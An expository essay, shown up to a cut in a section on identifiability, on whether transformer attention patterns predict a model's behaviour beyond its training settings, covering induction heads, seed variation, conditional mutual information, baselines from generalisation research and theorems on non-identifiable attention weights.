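# Whether attention patterns predict a model's behaviour better than its training settings do

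## Attention, training settings and the question of added information

Attention is an operation that a neural network uses to combine information from different parts of its input. For each position in a text, the network computes attention weights, which are non-negative numbers that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the information it holds about the various positions. Anyone with access to the model can read these weights and plot them as a coloured map over the words, and researchers have often treated such maps as explanations of what the network does. The weights may also help predict how a model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. A model's architecture, optimiser settings and training data already narrow down its behaviour considerably, and its developers know all of them before training begins. For a forecaster who knows these too, attention weights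 are useful only if they provide additional information about the model's behaviour.

### How attention works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network architecture built around attention. The transformer is now the dominant design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals.

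A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. From every vector it computes three more by multiplying with matrices whose entries it learned in training. In the account that *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) gives, the query represents the information relevant to a position, the key represents what a position has to offer, and the value holds the content that other positions can draw on. The score for a pair of positions is the dot product of one position's query and the other's key: multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add up. For all positions at once, the operation is

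Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in a key. Dot products tend to grow with d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would leave almost no signal to learn from, hence the division by √d. The softmax function turns a row of scores into attention weights. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all.

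Suppose a network is processing the words "film was dull", and the scaled scores for some later position are 1, 0 and 2. Raising e to each score gives 2.718, 1 and 7.389, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by this total gives attention weights of 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. For simplicity, let the values be single numbers, with 1 for "film", 0 for "was" and −3 for "dull". The output is the weighted average 0.245 × 1 + 0.090 × 0 + 0.665 × (−3), or −1.75. "Dull" has both the largest weight and the largest effect. If its value had been 0, it would have contributed nothing, even though its weight would still have been 0.665. To correct for this before interpreting the weights, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, multiply each weight by the length of the value vector and rescale, because attention often goes to uninformative tokens such as the marker at the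 start of a prompt.

An attention head carries out this computation with its own matrices. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues had eight heads in each attention block, with keys and values of 64 numbers each, and six layers in each of its two halves. Each layer also contains a feed-forward network, which transforms every position separately. Barez and colleagues explain that each head and feed-forward network adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so one head's contribution is one term in a long sum. A head's attention weights therefore show the proportions in which it mixes information from different positions, but not how later layers use the result.

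(The word "weights" also refers to a network's learned parameters, the entries of its matrices. Those stay fixed once training ends, while attention weights come out differently for every input.)

### From heatmaps to named heads

Vaswani and colleagues wrote that attention "could yield more interpretable models", and that many of their model's attention heads appeared to follow the syntax and meaning of sentences. An attention-based explanation goes further because it is a claim about why or how a model decides, drawn from its attention weights.

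The simplest form of the claim comes with a heatmap, a picture of a text in which darker words have larger attention weights. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats heatmaps as claims about which parts of the input matter more than others to the model's decision. Someone who presents a heatmap of "film was dull" with "dull" darkest is claiming that "dull" mattered most to a negative verdict. That claim covers only one input, and in a model with many heads it also depends on which head the person chose to draw or how they averaged the heads.

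An attention pattern is a regularity across many inputs. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of the field, gives the examples of a head that links verbs to their objects ("baked" to "cake") and another that links pronouns to the people they refer to ("her" to "lawyer"). Researchers who name such a head usually attribute a function to it as well. The standard example is the induction head, as defined in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). If a text contains token A followed by B, and A then appears again, the head attends to B (gives it a large weight) and makes B more likely as the next token. At the second "Mrs" in a story about Mrs Dalloway, it attends to "Dalloway".

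Attention weights directly show only one of the two parts of that definition. They show that the head attends to B, but not whether it then raises the probability of B. Feucht and colleagues measured both in the language model Llama-2-7b, scoring every head on how strongly it attends to the token due to be copied and, separately, on how much its output raises that token's probability. The two scores correlated at 0.63, so a head's attention is a fair guide to what the head does, with plenty of exceptions.

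A named head type has an advantage over a heatmap for prediction because its presence or absence is a fact about the whole model, which investigators can compare across models.

### Configuration, seed and run

The training configuration consists of the architecture, the optimiser settings and the data, which developers choose before training. For the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, it included six layers and eight heads, the Adam optimiser, 100,000 training steps and, for the German version, about 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs. The training configuration does not include the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. In *PolyPythias* by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), a collection of language models trained repeatedly under different seeds, those elements are the initial parameter values and the order of the data. *Reproducibility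 is the New Copyleft* (2026) also lists dropout masks, which switch off parts of the network at each training step.

Configuration, seed and training procedure together determine the trained model, though strictly only if the procedure includes the software and hardware. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the guidance for a widely used training library, identical seeds may still give different results across software releases, platforms or types of processor. One reason is that computers round intermediate sums, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and chips that add many numbers in parallel do not always add them in the same order. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), training one network 1,000 times produced 1,000 different sets of parameters, with a single operation of this kind as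 the only source of variation.

Knowing that a run used random seed 7 rather than 8 doesn't help predict how training will turn out, because the only way to learn a seed's effect is to carry out the run. Attention patterns come from the finished model and can reflect what happened in that run. An investigator might therefore use them to learn how a particular run turned out, which is information "beyond configuration" because the configuration indicates only what runs of that kind tend to produce.

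Attention patterns can add information to the training settings only if runs with the same settings end in different behaviour. Van der Wal and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and the same code, data and settings throughout. With two exceptions, models of the same size reached similar accuracy, but their individual answers to multiple-choice questions differed much more. By the end of training, agreement between runs with different seeds was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

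These models are small, and such differences may shrink with size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models from different seeds assign to the next token. The models' predictions became more similar early in training and then diverged. The larger models' predictions later converged again, but the smaller models' did not.

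The kind of test data matters even more. In-distribution data are new inputs of the same kind as the training data, and out-of-distribution data differ from the training data systematically. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial parameters of the small classifier on top. On in-distribution sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The out-of-distribution test included pairs with subject and object exchanged, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on those pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Someone who knew the training configuration could have predicted the in-distribution score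 to within about a point, but could hardly have predicted the score on the exchanged pairs. If attention patterns add any information, they are most likely to do so for out-of-distribution behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) set out to predict this behaviour in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, using several hundred small transformers, most of them classifiers of parenthesis strings.

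### Sensible, faithful or predictive

People who ask whether attention "explains" a model may be asking any of three questions, and answering one doesn't settle the others. The first is whether the attention is plausible, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as how convincing an interpretation is to humans. The second is whether it is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. The third is whether it predicts the model's behaviour.

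Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger of confusing plausibility with faithfulness by describing a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model's reasoning, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. They doubt that any method will ever be strictly faithful, and argue for assessing faithfulness by degree. The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness is still in use, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about faithfulness, treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

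The usual test of faithfulness is ablation, in which researchers disable or flatten part of a model and see what changes. In the "film was dull" example, an investigator could set the head's output to zero or give all three words an equal attention weight of one third. Equal weights move the output from −1.75 to −0.67. If the model's verdict on the film stays the same, the original weights probably did not produce it. Feucht and colleagues instead replaced the outputs of 32 induction heads in Llama-2-7b with their averages over unrelated documents. The model could no longer copy a sentence word for word and paraphrased it, turning "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines". This is good evidence that these heads do the literal copying.

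A null result from ablation is harder to interpret. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, even when the job matters. Ablation can also push a network into states that never occur in ordinary use. Replacing a head's output with an average reduces this risk.

A signal can predict a model's behaviour well without being faithful to its reasoning, as a hypothetical case from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing, trust those answers more, and so make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves use the case to warn that users' success is no evidence of faithfulness.

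An explanation can be faithful to how each model works without helping to predict how models differ. Suppose ablation showed that induction heads do the copying in each of 100 models. That explanation would be faithful in every case but useless for telling the models apart, because a signal can predict differences between models only if it varies between them. The long dispute over attention as explanation has mostly concerned faithfulness, so its conclusions do not carry over directly to prediction.

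The word "predict" has two uses in this literature. Li and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers often test their accounts by predicting the effect of an intervention, such as an ablation. Here, the word refers to predicting what an intact model will do with a new input.

### A model's rule and a single output

Some studies use attention to try to predict which rule a model follows, such as whether a classifier of parenthesis strings checks that the brackets nest properly or merely counts them. Others try to predict what one trained model does on a single input, such as whether it will answer a given question correctly.

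Researchers can measure success on either target by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, suppose a predictor scores four models, two of which follow the nesting rule. It gives those two 0.9 and 0.4, and the other two 0.6 and 0.1. The nesting model has the higher score in three of the four possible pairings of a nesting model with one of the others, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1. Ties count as half, so a predictor that gives every case the same score gets exactly 0.5, the level expected from guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all four by ten would leave it at 0.75, even if the new scores were poor estimates of probability.

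When the goal is to predict which rule a model learned, each case is a trained model. Training settings can differ between cases, and a predictor that uses only those settings may do well. If deep networks usually learn to nest and shallow ones usually learn to count, the number of layers alone will rank most models correctly, and a predictor based on attention has to improve on that. Settings cannot rank models that share them, so any success among those models must come from information about the individual runs.

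When the target is a single output, each case is an input to the same model. The architecture, optimiser settings and training data are then identical for all cases, so a predictor that sees only these has an AUROC of 0.5 by construction. Because beating that predictor is no achievement, attention patterns have to be compared with something that varies from input to input, such as the length of the question, the words in it, or the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. Anyone with the model can also run it to see the output. That leaves predicting either something that running the model does not reveal, such as whether the answer is correct, or what an observer could have foreseen without running it.

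Each additional example of a model's rule requires another training run, whereas a single trained model provides a new example of a response for every input it is given.

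## How to test whether a signal adds to the training settings

Training settings can influence both a model's attention and its behaviour, so the two may be correlated even when attention adds no information about an individual run beyond its settings. A fair test therefore measures how much the attention signal improves forecasts that already use the settings. This improvement is the signal's incremental value, and information theory has an exact measure for it.

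### Conditional mutual information

Let Y stand for a model's behaviour, such as whether it follows a rule, A for the attention signal and C for the training configuration. The entropy of Y, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measures in bits how uncertain a forecaster is about the behaviour. It is 1 bit when half the models follow the rule, 0.469 bits when nine in ten do, and zero when all of them do. H(Y | C) is the average uncertainty that remains once the forecaster knows the configuration, and H(Y | C, A) is what remains after the forecaster sees the signal too. Conditional mutual information is the difference between them:

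I(Y; A | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, A)

An equivalent formula works directly from counts of models:

I(Y; A | C) = Σ p(c) Σ p(y, a | c) log₂ [ p(y, a | c) / ( p(y | c) p(a | c) ) ]

The outer sum runs over configurations and the inner sum over combinations of behaviour and signal. The fraction compares how often a behaviour and a signal occur together within configuration c with how often they would if they were unrelated. If they are unrelated in every configuration, all the fractions equal 1, their logarithms are zero, and the signal adds nothing.

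The chain rule connects this quantity to what the settings provide on their own:

I(Y; C, A) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; A | C)

The left side is the total information that the settings and the signal together provide about behaviour. I(Y; C) is the part from the settings alone, and the remaining term is what the signal adds. The same total also equals I(Y; A) + I(Y; C | A), which counts any information that both sources carry as the signal's. Counting the settings first makes sense for forecasting because they are available earlier and take no extra work to obtain.

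A signal cannot add more than H(Y | C), the uncertainty about behaviour that remains once the configuration is known, but it can add more than it provides on its own. Suppose two configurations have the same number of models, and half the models in each follow a rule. A signal fires for exactly the models that follow the rule in the first configuration, and for exactly those that don't in the second. Across all the models, the signal alone predicts rule-following no better than chance, but combined with the configuration it predicts every case correctly.

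### A worked example

Suppose investigators train 100 models with configuration X and 100 with configuration Z, and 90 of the X models and 10 of the Z models follow a rule. One attention signal, the configuration marker, appears in 80% of X models and 20% of Z models. Within each configuration, it is equally common in models that follow the rule and models that don't.

| Configuration | Follows rule, signal fires | Follows rule, signal silent | Breaks rule, signal fires | Breaks rule, signal silent |
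|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 8 | 18 | 72 |
| Both | 74 | 26 | 26 | 74 |

If we pool the 200 models and predict that a model follows the rule only when the signal fires, we are right about 148 of them, or 74%. The mutual information between signal and behaviour is 1 − 0.827, or about 0.17 bits. Within each configuration, however, the signal adds no information about behaviour, so the conditional mutual information given the configuration is exactly zero. For example, 90 of the 100 X models follow the rule. The rate is the same whether the signal fires (72 out of 80) or is silent (18 out of 20).

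A behaviour marker fires in 90% of rule-followers and 10% of the other models within each configuration. In X, it fires in 81 of the 90 rule-followers and 1 of the 10 others. When it fires, the chance that an X model follows the rule rises from 90% to 81 out of 82, or nearly 99%. When it doesn't fire, the chance drops to 9 out of 18, or 50%. The average uncertainty falls from 0.469 to 0.258 bits in X, and also in Z because Z is a mirror image of X. The behaviour marker adds about 0.21 bits to the 0.53 bits that the configuration already provides.

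The behaviour marker helps the forecaster know which guesses to doubt, but it doesn't make the best guesses more accurate. Knowing only the configuration, the forecaster predicts the rule for every X model and against it for every Z model, and is right 90% of the time. With the marker, the silent X models split nine to nine, so either guess is right for half of them and the total stays at 90%. The improvement therefore doesn't show up in a count of correct guesses, but it does show up in AUROC, which rises from 0.90 to 0.97.

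Chance becomes a problem with fewer models, because an estimate of mutual information calculated from counts cannot fall below zero. When the true value is zero, chance can therefore only raise the estimate. If the signal and the behaviour each take two values and the signal adds nothing, the estimate is too high by about 1/(2N ln 2) bits on average, where N is the number of models per configuration. This is 0.007 bits with 100 models but about 0.05 with 15. Investigators can check for this error by shuffling the signal among models with the same configuration and repeating the calculation. If the real estimate is no higher than the shuffled ones, they have no evidence that the signal adds anything.

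### Controls from research on generalisation

This kind of control comes from research on a different problem. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) studied which properties of a trained image classifier predict its generalisation gap, the difference between its error rate on its training images and its error rate on new images from the same distribution. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks, which pass small learned filters over a picture and contain no attention. They tested more than 40 measures, including the overall size of the parameters and the sharpness of the solution (how little the parameters have to change before the network starts making errors on its training data).

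Jiang and colleagues built their main collection from seven settings with three values each, giving 2,187 combinations. The settings were depth, width, optimiser, learning rate, batch size (the number of examples per training step), dropout and weight decay (which pushes parameters towards small values during training). They warned that any one of these settings could change both the measure and the gap, making the measure look predictive even if it had no connection of its own with the gap.

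Jiang and colleagues began with Kendall's rank correlation. Each pair of networks scores 1 if the measure and the gap put the pair in the same order and −1 if they put it in opposite orders, and the correlation is the average over all pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, an unrelated one about zero, and a reversed one −1. For the controlled version, they formed small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, calculated the correlation within each group, and averaged the results, first over the groups for each setting and then over the seven settings.

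A hypothetical measure that perfectly captures a network's depth but is random between networks of equal depth would have a respectable rank correlation of 0.362 overall in this collection. Under the control, its correlation would be only 0.11, because it helps with just one of the seven settings.

A measure can score well under this control without adding anything to the settings. The control detects a measure that tracks one setting but not one that tracks them all, because one setting still varies within each group and a forecaster who knows its value can use it. Jiang and colleagues reported how well each setting ranks the networks when its values are put in their conventional order, for example with larger learning rates expected to generalise better. The correlations were 0.97 for dropout, 0.91 for depth, between 0.65 and 0.74 for weight decay, learning rate and batch size, 0.17 for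 width and −0.06 for the optimiser. A rule that used all seven settings without examining the networks would average 0.59 under the control. The best variant of sharpness, from the family of measures that performed best overall, averaged 0.52.

Their conditional test is closer to I(Y; A | C). For every pair of networks, they recorded which had the higher measure and which had the larger gap. They calculated the mutual information between these two comparisons within groups of networks that shared particular settings. They then divided it by the remaining entropy of the gap comparison to put the result on a scale from 0 to 1. (In the worked example, the same division gives the behaviour marker 0.211/0.469, or 0.45.) A measure's final score is its lowest result across all choices of up to two settings to hold fixed.

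One of the measures, a bound calculated from the spectral norms of a network's layers (how much each layer can stretch its input), behaved much like the configuration marker. Its normalised information was 0.08 when Jiang and colleagues held depth fixed, but between 0.20 and 0.28 when they held any other single setting fixed. They concluded that most of its predictive power came from capturing depth. The value fell to 0.036 when they fixed the least favourable pair of settings.

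They also included measures whose correct scores they could anticipate. The VC dimension, a classical measure of how flexible a class of models is, depends here only on depth and width, so it scored 0.00 once they held both fixed. Random numbers scored 0.0001. The true gap with random noise added, typically five percentage points, scored 0.05, about the same as the best variant of sharpness. A fairly informative measure can therefore have a very low score.

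A measure that reflects three settings at once could still pass a test that holds only two fixed. Jiang and colleagues could not hold all seven settings fixed, because their main collection has only one network per configuration and there would be nothing to compare.

### The 2020 competition and Simpson's paradox

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, used the conditional test to score a public contest for better predictors of the generalisation gap. Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned a single number. The organisers then grouped the networks by their settings (two learning rates and two depths, for instance, give four groups) and calculated the normalised information within the groups. They ranked entries by this score alone.

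*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) reports that the competition used 550 networks in eight tasks, four of which the organisers kept back for the final ranking. The winning entry averaged 22.9 out of 100 on those four. It combined a measure of how neatly the network's internal representations cluster by class with the network's accuracy on blends of its training images. The runner-up, which tested how well networks cope with altered training images, scored about three quarters lower on the final tasks than on the development tasks. Measures refined on one collection of models can therefore fail on the next. Searching many attention heads for one that predicts well carries the same risk, so the chosen signal should be tested on models that were not used to choose it.

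The organisers remarked that a good measure should also rank networks that share all their settings and differ only by chance. They could not test this because their collections, too, contained only one network per combination of settings. The competition rewarded measures that add information beyond some of the settings, but it did not test whether any measure adds information beyond all of them together.

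Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found a more drastic effect of pooling in the competition's models. This was Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Their measure Alpha describes how quickly the largest eigenvalues of a network's weight matrices thin out (eigenvalues reflect how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions). Their theory implied that better networks have a lower Alpha. In 54 networks trained to read house numbers, Alpha did fall as accuracy rose within each group of equal depth, but it rose with accuracy when they pooled the groups. A measure based on the size of the largest eigenvalue showed the opposite pattern, rising with accuracy within the depth groups, with one possible exception, and falling with accuracy in the pooled set.

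Each group held only 18 networks, so the exact slopes are uncertain, but someone who used the pooled relationship to choose between two networks of equal depth would tend to pick the worse one. The configuration marker is a milder case because its pooled trend disappears within configurations but doesn't reverse.

Conditional mutual information handles the pooling problem, but it ignores the direction of a relationship. The spectral bound, for example, had the highest conditional score among the measures based on parameter size, even though it ranked networks backwards, with an overall correlation of −0.54. A signal that is evidence for the rule in one configuration and against it in another receives full credit in both. Nobody can use such a signal in a configuration they have not yet tried, because they don't know its direction there.

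### Baselines and what each rules out

The simplest comparison is with the base rate, which means predicting the most common outcome for every model. In configuration X this is right 90% of the time, so a signal with 88% accuracy there would be worse than no signal. This comparison rules out success that comes only from one outcome being common. AUROC accounts for this automatically.

A configuration baseline predicts behaviour from the training settings alone, and is used to rule out signals that only reflect those settings. It has to be flexible enough to capture interactions, where the effect of one setting depends on another. Li and colleagues used a logistic regression on depth, width and weight decay, which adds up a fixed contribution from each setting and converts the total into a probability. In their parenthesis classifiers, however, weight decay pushed two-layer models towards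 the nesting rule and three-layer models towards the counting rule, and no fixed contribution for weight decay can fit both effects. An attention signal could then improve on the baseline by supplying information about the settings that the regression could not use.

With several runs per configuration, a lookup table avoids this problem. For each configuration, it predicts the share of earlier runs that followed the rule. It can represent any interaction between settings, but it needs enough runs to estimate every share and can't make predictions for configurations it doesn't include. A model built from decision trees can also capture interactions, and it can make predictions for new configurations, though less reliably.

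A model's accuracy, loss or confidence on in-distribution data may also indicate how it will behave on unusual inputs, and anyone who can run the model can measure them. If these measures predict behaviour as well as attention patterns do, there is no need to examine attention. Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network at about the same loss, because otherwise the loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap. Even the small differences in loss that remained had a rank correlation of 0.15 with the gap. Li and colleagues similarly studied only classifiers with at least 99% in-distribution accuracy. That largely removes accuracy as an explanation, but two models with equal accuracy can still differ in their confidence and in which few inputs they get wrong.

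An investigator can test whether interpreting an attention pattern helps predict behaviour by comparing a named head with generic attention statistics. These are simple summaries, such as the largest attention weight or the share of attention on the last tenth of the input, which the investigator gives to a prediction algorithm without any theory of the task. Li and colleagues included 15 such numbers for comparison. If the statistics predict as well as the named head does, attention still carries information about behaviour, but the investigator did not need to interpret the head to extract it.

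Comparing attention with other internal signals shows whether it has any particular advantage. The size of the parameters, the sharpness of the solution and the vectors inside the network may all reflect how a run turned out. *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues, 2021), a study of convolutional networks, offers a model for the comparison. It proposed a measure called prunability, the smallest fraction of its parameters that a network can keep without a marked increase in its training loss. Across 324 networks, prunability had a rank correlation of 0.65 with generalisation, but only 0.22 when the researchers varied one setting at a time. The correlation was 0.70 when they varied dropout, but there was none when they varied weight decay.

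Kuhn and colleagues then compared prunability with established measures. A measure based on margins did better both overall (0.81) and one setting at a time (0.33). Margins are the distances between training examples and the boundary where the network's answer would change. They also calculated the conditional mutual information between prunability and the other measures to see which ones prunability duplicated. It overlapped most with a measure of robustness to random changes in the parameters. The same calculation could show whether an attention signal duplicates an easier measurement.

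The hardest alternative for an attention signal to beat is a small direct test, in which the investigator runs the model on a few of the unusual inputs and checks its answers. Suppose models that follow the nesting rule reject 90% of badly nested strings, and models that only count brackets reject 5%. If errors on different strings are independent, a majority vote over ten strings will misclassify either kind of model less than once in 500 times. An attention signal has little practical use where such a test is possible. It could be useful where nobody has examples of the unusual inputs, or where trying them is expensive or dangerous.

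Even an artificial version of the direct test performed very well on the competition's image tasks. Mouton describes a later method that generates synthetic test images and measures each network's accuracy on them. It averaged 50.9 on the development tasks, while the competition entries and other later methods he lists scored between 19.9 and 39.0. Two of the four final tasks had too few training images for the generator to work. Mouton objects that the method doesn't link a network's characteristics to its ability to generalise. That objection is fair if the aim is to understand generalisation, but any internal signal used to forecast behaviour still has to predict it better than the synthetic images do.

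### Ways of dividing the models

The result also depends on which models investigators use to fit their predictors and which they use to score them. The table gives each predictor's AUROC in the worked example, assuming there are enough models to estimate every rate exactly.

| Predictor and models scored | Configuration marker | Behaviour marker |
|---|---|---|
| Signal alone, both configurations | 0.74 | 0.90 |
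| Settings alone, both configurations | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Signal alone, one configuration | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Settings alone, one configuration | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Settings and signal combined, both configurations | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In a random split, investigators fit predictors on some of the models and score them on the rest, with runs from every configuration in both groups. This matches the case of a developer who repeats a familiar configuration and wants to know how the new run turned out. The configuration baseline is strongest here because its fitting data include other runs with the same settings.

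Comparing the signal with the baseline in a random split is informative only when the signal scores higher. If attention alone carries more information about behaviour than the settings do, it must add to them, since the two together carry at least as much as attention alone. A signal that scores lower may or may not add information. The configuration marker scores 0.74 against 0.90 for the settings and adds nothing. A weaker version of the behaviour marker, which fires in 80% of rule-followers and 20% of the others within each configuration, scores 0.80 against 0.90 but adds about 0.10 bits.

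Investigators can instead hold out whole configurations, fitting the predictors on some settings and scoring them on models trained with others. This tests whether a signal still predicts behaviour when the training procedure changes, as it must to be useful on a new kind of model. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, used 24 measures to predict whether a change of settings would raise or lower the generalisation gap in convolutional networks, over more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. Every measure, including those that did well on average, failed completely under some change of settings. Most worked adequately for changes in the amount of training data, but all worked poorly for changes in width and depth. Dziugaite and colleagues argue that averages hide such failures, and that investigators should report the worst case.

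They use a linear classifier to show why a good measure can break down. The classifier sorts inputs by which side of a boundary they fall on, and doubling all its weights leaves every decision unchanged. The size of the weights can still indicate how well the classifier will generalise, because the usual training method gives larger weights to classifiers that separate the data less cleanly. Altering the weights after training breaks that connection. An attention pattern may similarly predict behaviour only while models learn in the usual way.

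Testing on held-out configurations automatically puts the configuration baseline at a disadvantage. If all the scored models have the same settings, the baseline gives them all the same score, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5 however strongly the settings affect behaviour. In the worked example, the settings have an AUROC of 0.90 across both configurations and 0.50 within either one. If a few settings still vary among the scored models, the baseline's AUROC can differ slightly from 0.5. For example, Li and colleagues held out one pairing of depth and weight decay at a time, so each held-out group still included some models with two heads per layer and some with four.

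A baseline score near chance in such a test is therefore a result of the design, and beating it shows only that the attention signal does better than random guessing. The important result is how far the signal scores above 0.5. The test measures how well the baseline predicts only if the investigator ranks models from several new configurations together. The baseline then has to extrapolate, perhaps from networks with two and three layers to networks with four and five.

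A within-configuration comparison deliberately uses the same fact. The investigator compares models that share all their settings and differ only in random seed, calculates how well the signal ranks them, and repeats this for each configuration. This is the most direct test of whether I(Y; A | C) is above zero, and it needs no configuration baseline, so there is no risk of choosing one that is too rigid.

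Computing an AUROC within each configuration requires many runs. If 13 of 15 runs follow the rule, the AUROC depends on how the signal ranks just two exceptions. Configurations where every run behaves alike have no AUROC and must be left out, which can exaggerate the signal's practical value. If half the configurations always produce the same behaviour and the signal adds 0.2 bits in each of the others, its average contribution is 0.1 bits, because conditional mutual information weights each configuration by how common it is.

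To measure how much the attention signal adds over the whole collection, the investigator fits one predictor on the settings and another, equally flexible, on the settings plus the signal, then scores both on the same randomly held-out models. The score can be AUROC or log loss, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability a predictor assigned to the actual outcome. If both predictors give accurate probabilities, the expected reduction in log loss equals I(Y; A | C). Adding the behaviour marker reduces log loss from 0.469 to 0.258, while adding the configuration marker leaves it at 0.469.

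Li and colleagues used random splits, held-out settings and comparisons between models with the same depth and weight decay. But they scored the attention signals and the settings separately, and did not report a predictor that combined them.

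## Mathematical limits on what attention reveals

A transformer can produce the same output with very different attention weights. Several theorems make this precise, and some researchers have concluded from them that attention patterns reveal little about how a model works. The theorems' importance for forecasting depends on whether they cover the models that training produces or only models that could exist in theory.

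### Different weights, same output

Suppose a head mixes three positions whose values are the numbers 1, 2 and 3. With attention weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the output is 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 3, or 2. With weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), it is again 2. A heatmap would highlight the middle position in the first case and the two ends in the second. The output is 2 whenever the outer weights are equal, so the middle weight could be anything from 0 to 1.

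In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that a head's attention weights are not identifiable when the input is long enough, meaning that other weights would give the same output on that input. If each value vector has d entries, an alternative set of weights must satisfy d equations to give the same output and one more to sum to one. With more than d + 1 positions, there are more unknowns than equations, so there are infinitely many solutions. Some of these also have no negative weights, because softmax weights are always above zero and a small enough change that satisfies the equations keeps them there.

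In BERT, which Brunner and colleagues studied, value vectors have 64 entries, so the attention weights stop being identifiable at 66 tokens. With an input of 512 tokens, the weights could change in at least 447 independent directions without affecting the output. But these changes may be tiny if many of the weights are close to zero.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that the head must also be able to produce the alternative weights from queries and keys. A head with 64-entry keys can only produce score matrices of rank 64 or less, meaning that at most 64 rows are linearly independent. For each of several film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, the researchers constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights, and every set would have required a score matrix of higher rank than the head could produce.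 But they constructed the alternatives at random, and random matrices nearly always have full rank, so the experiment doesn't rule out alternatives that the head could produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that attention weights are more identifiable than the original proof suggests, though still not reliably unique.

A trained model computes exactly one set of attention weights for each input, so an investigator can read them directly instead of inferring them from the output, despite non-identifiability. Two heads whose outputs agree on one input aren't interchangeable, because the difference in their attention can still matter on an unfamiliar input. If the heads in the example keep their weights while the values change to 1, 2 and 6, the outputs become 2.6 and 3.2.

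### Effective and efficient attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed a correction called effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that has no influence on the head's output. The value vectors determine which part this is, and the correction removes it by projecting the weights onto the remaining directions. In the example, both sets of weights become (1/7, 2/7, 3/7), which still gives an output of 2. These numbers add up to 6/7 instead of 1, and in other cases some are negative, so they are no longer shares of attention.

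On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, BERT's raw and effective attention became less correlated as the passages got longer. Raw attention in the middle layers had a large peak at the separator token, a marker that BERT places between pieces of text. The peak disappeared in effective attention, so it contributed little to the heads' outputs.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, tried to restore the interpretation of weights as shares. Their efficient attention uses a slightly different projection that also preserves the sum of the weights. Both sets of weights in the example become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which adds up to 1 and gives an output of 2. They also claim that efficient attention is never negative and offer a proof by induction that starts from two positions, but the claim fails with three. For the values 1, 2 and 3, weights of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) become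 about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15).

Effective and efficient attention may both discard information that a forecaster could use. Once the value vectors are known, both depend only on the head's output, so they add no information to it. This is reasonable when the aim is to explain that output. But both corrections make the two heads in the example look identical, even though the heads respond differently when the values are 1, 2 and 6.

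### What the whole function reveals

Brunner and colleagues considered a single input. In *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, Konda (October 2026) asked what a network's outputs on all possible inputs reveal about its attention, and obtained nearly the opposite answer. The result covers stacks of single-head attention layers in which every position can attend to every other. The networks have no feed-forward layers and none of the skip connections that carry a layer's input past it in an ordinary transformer.

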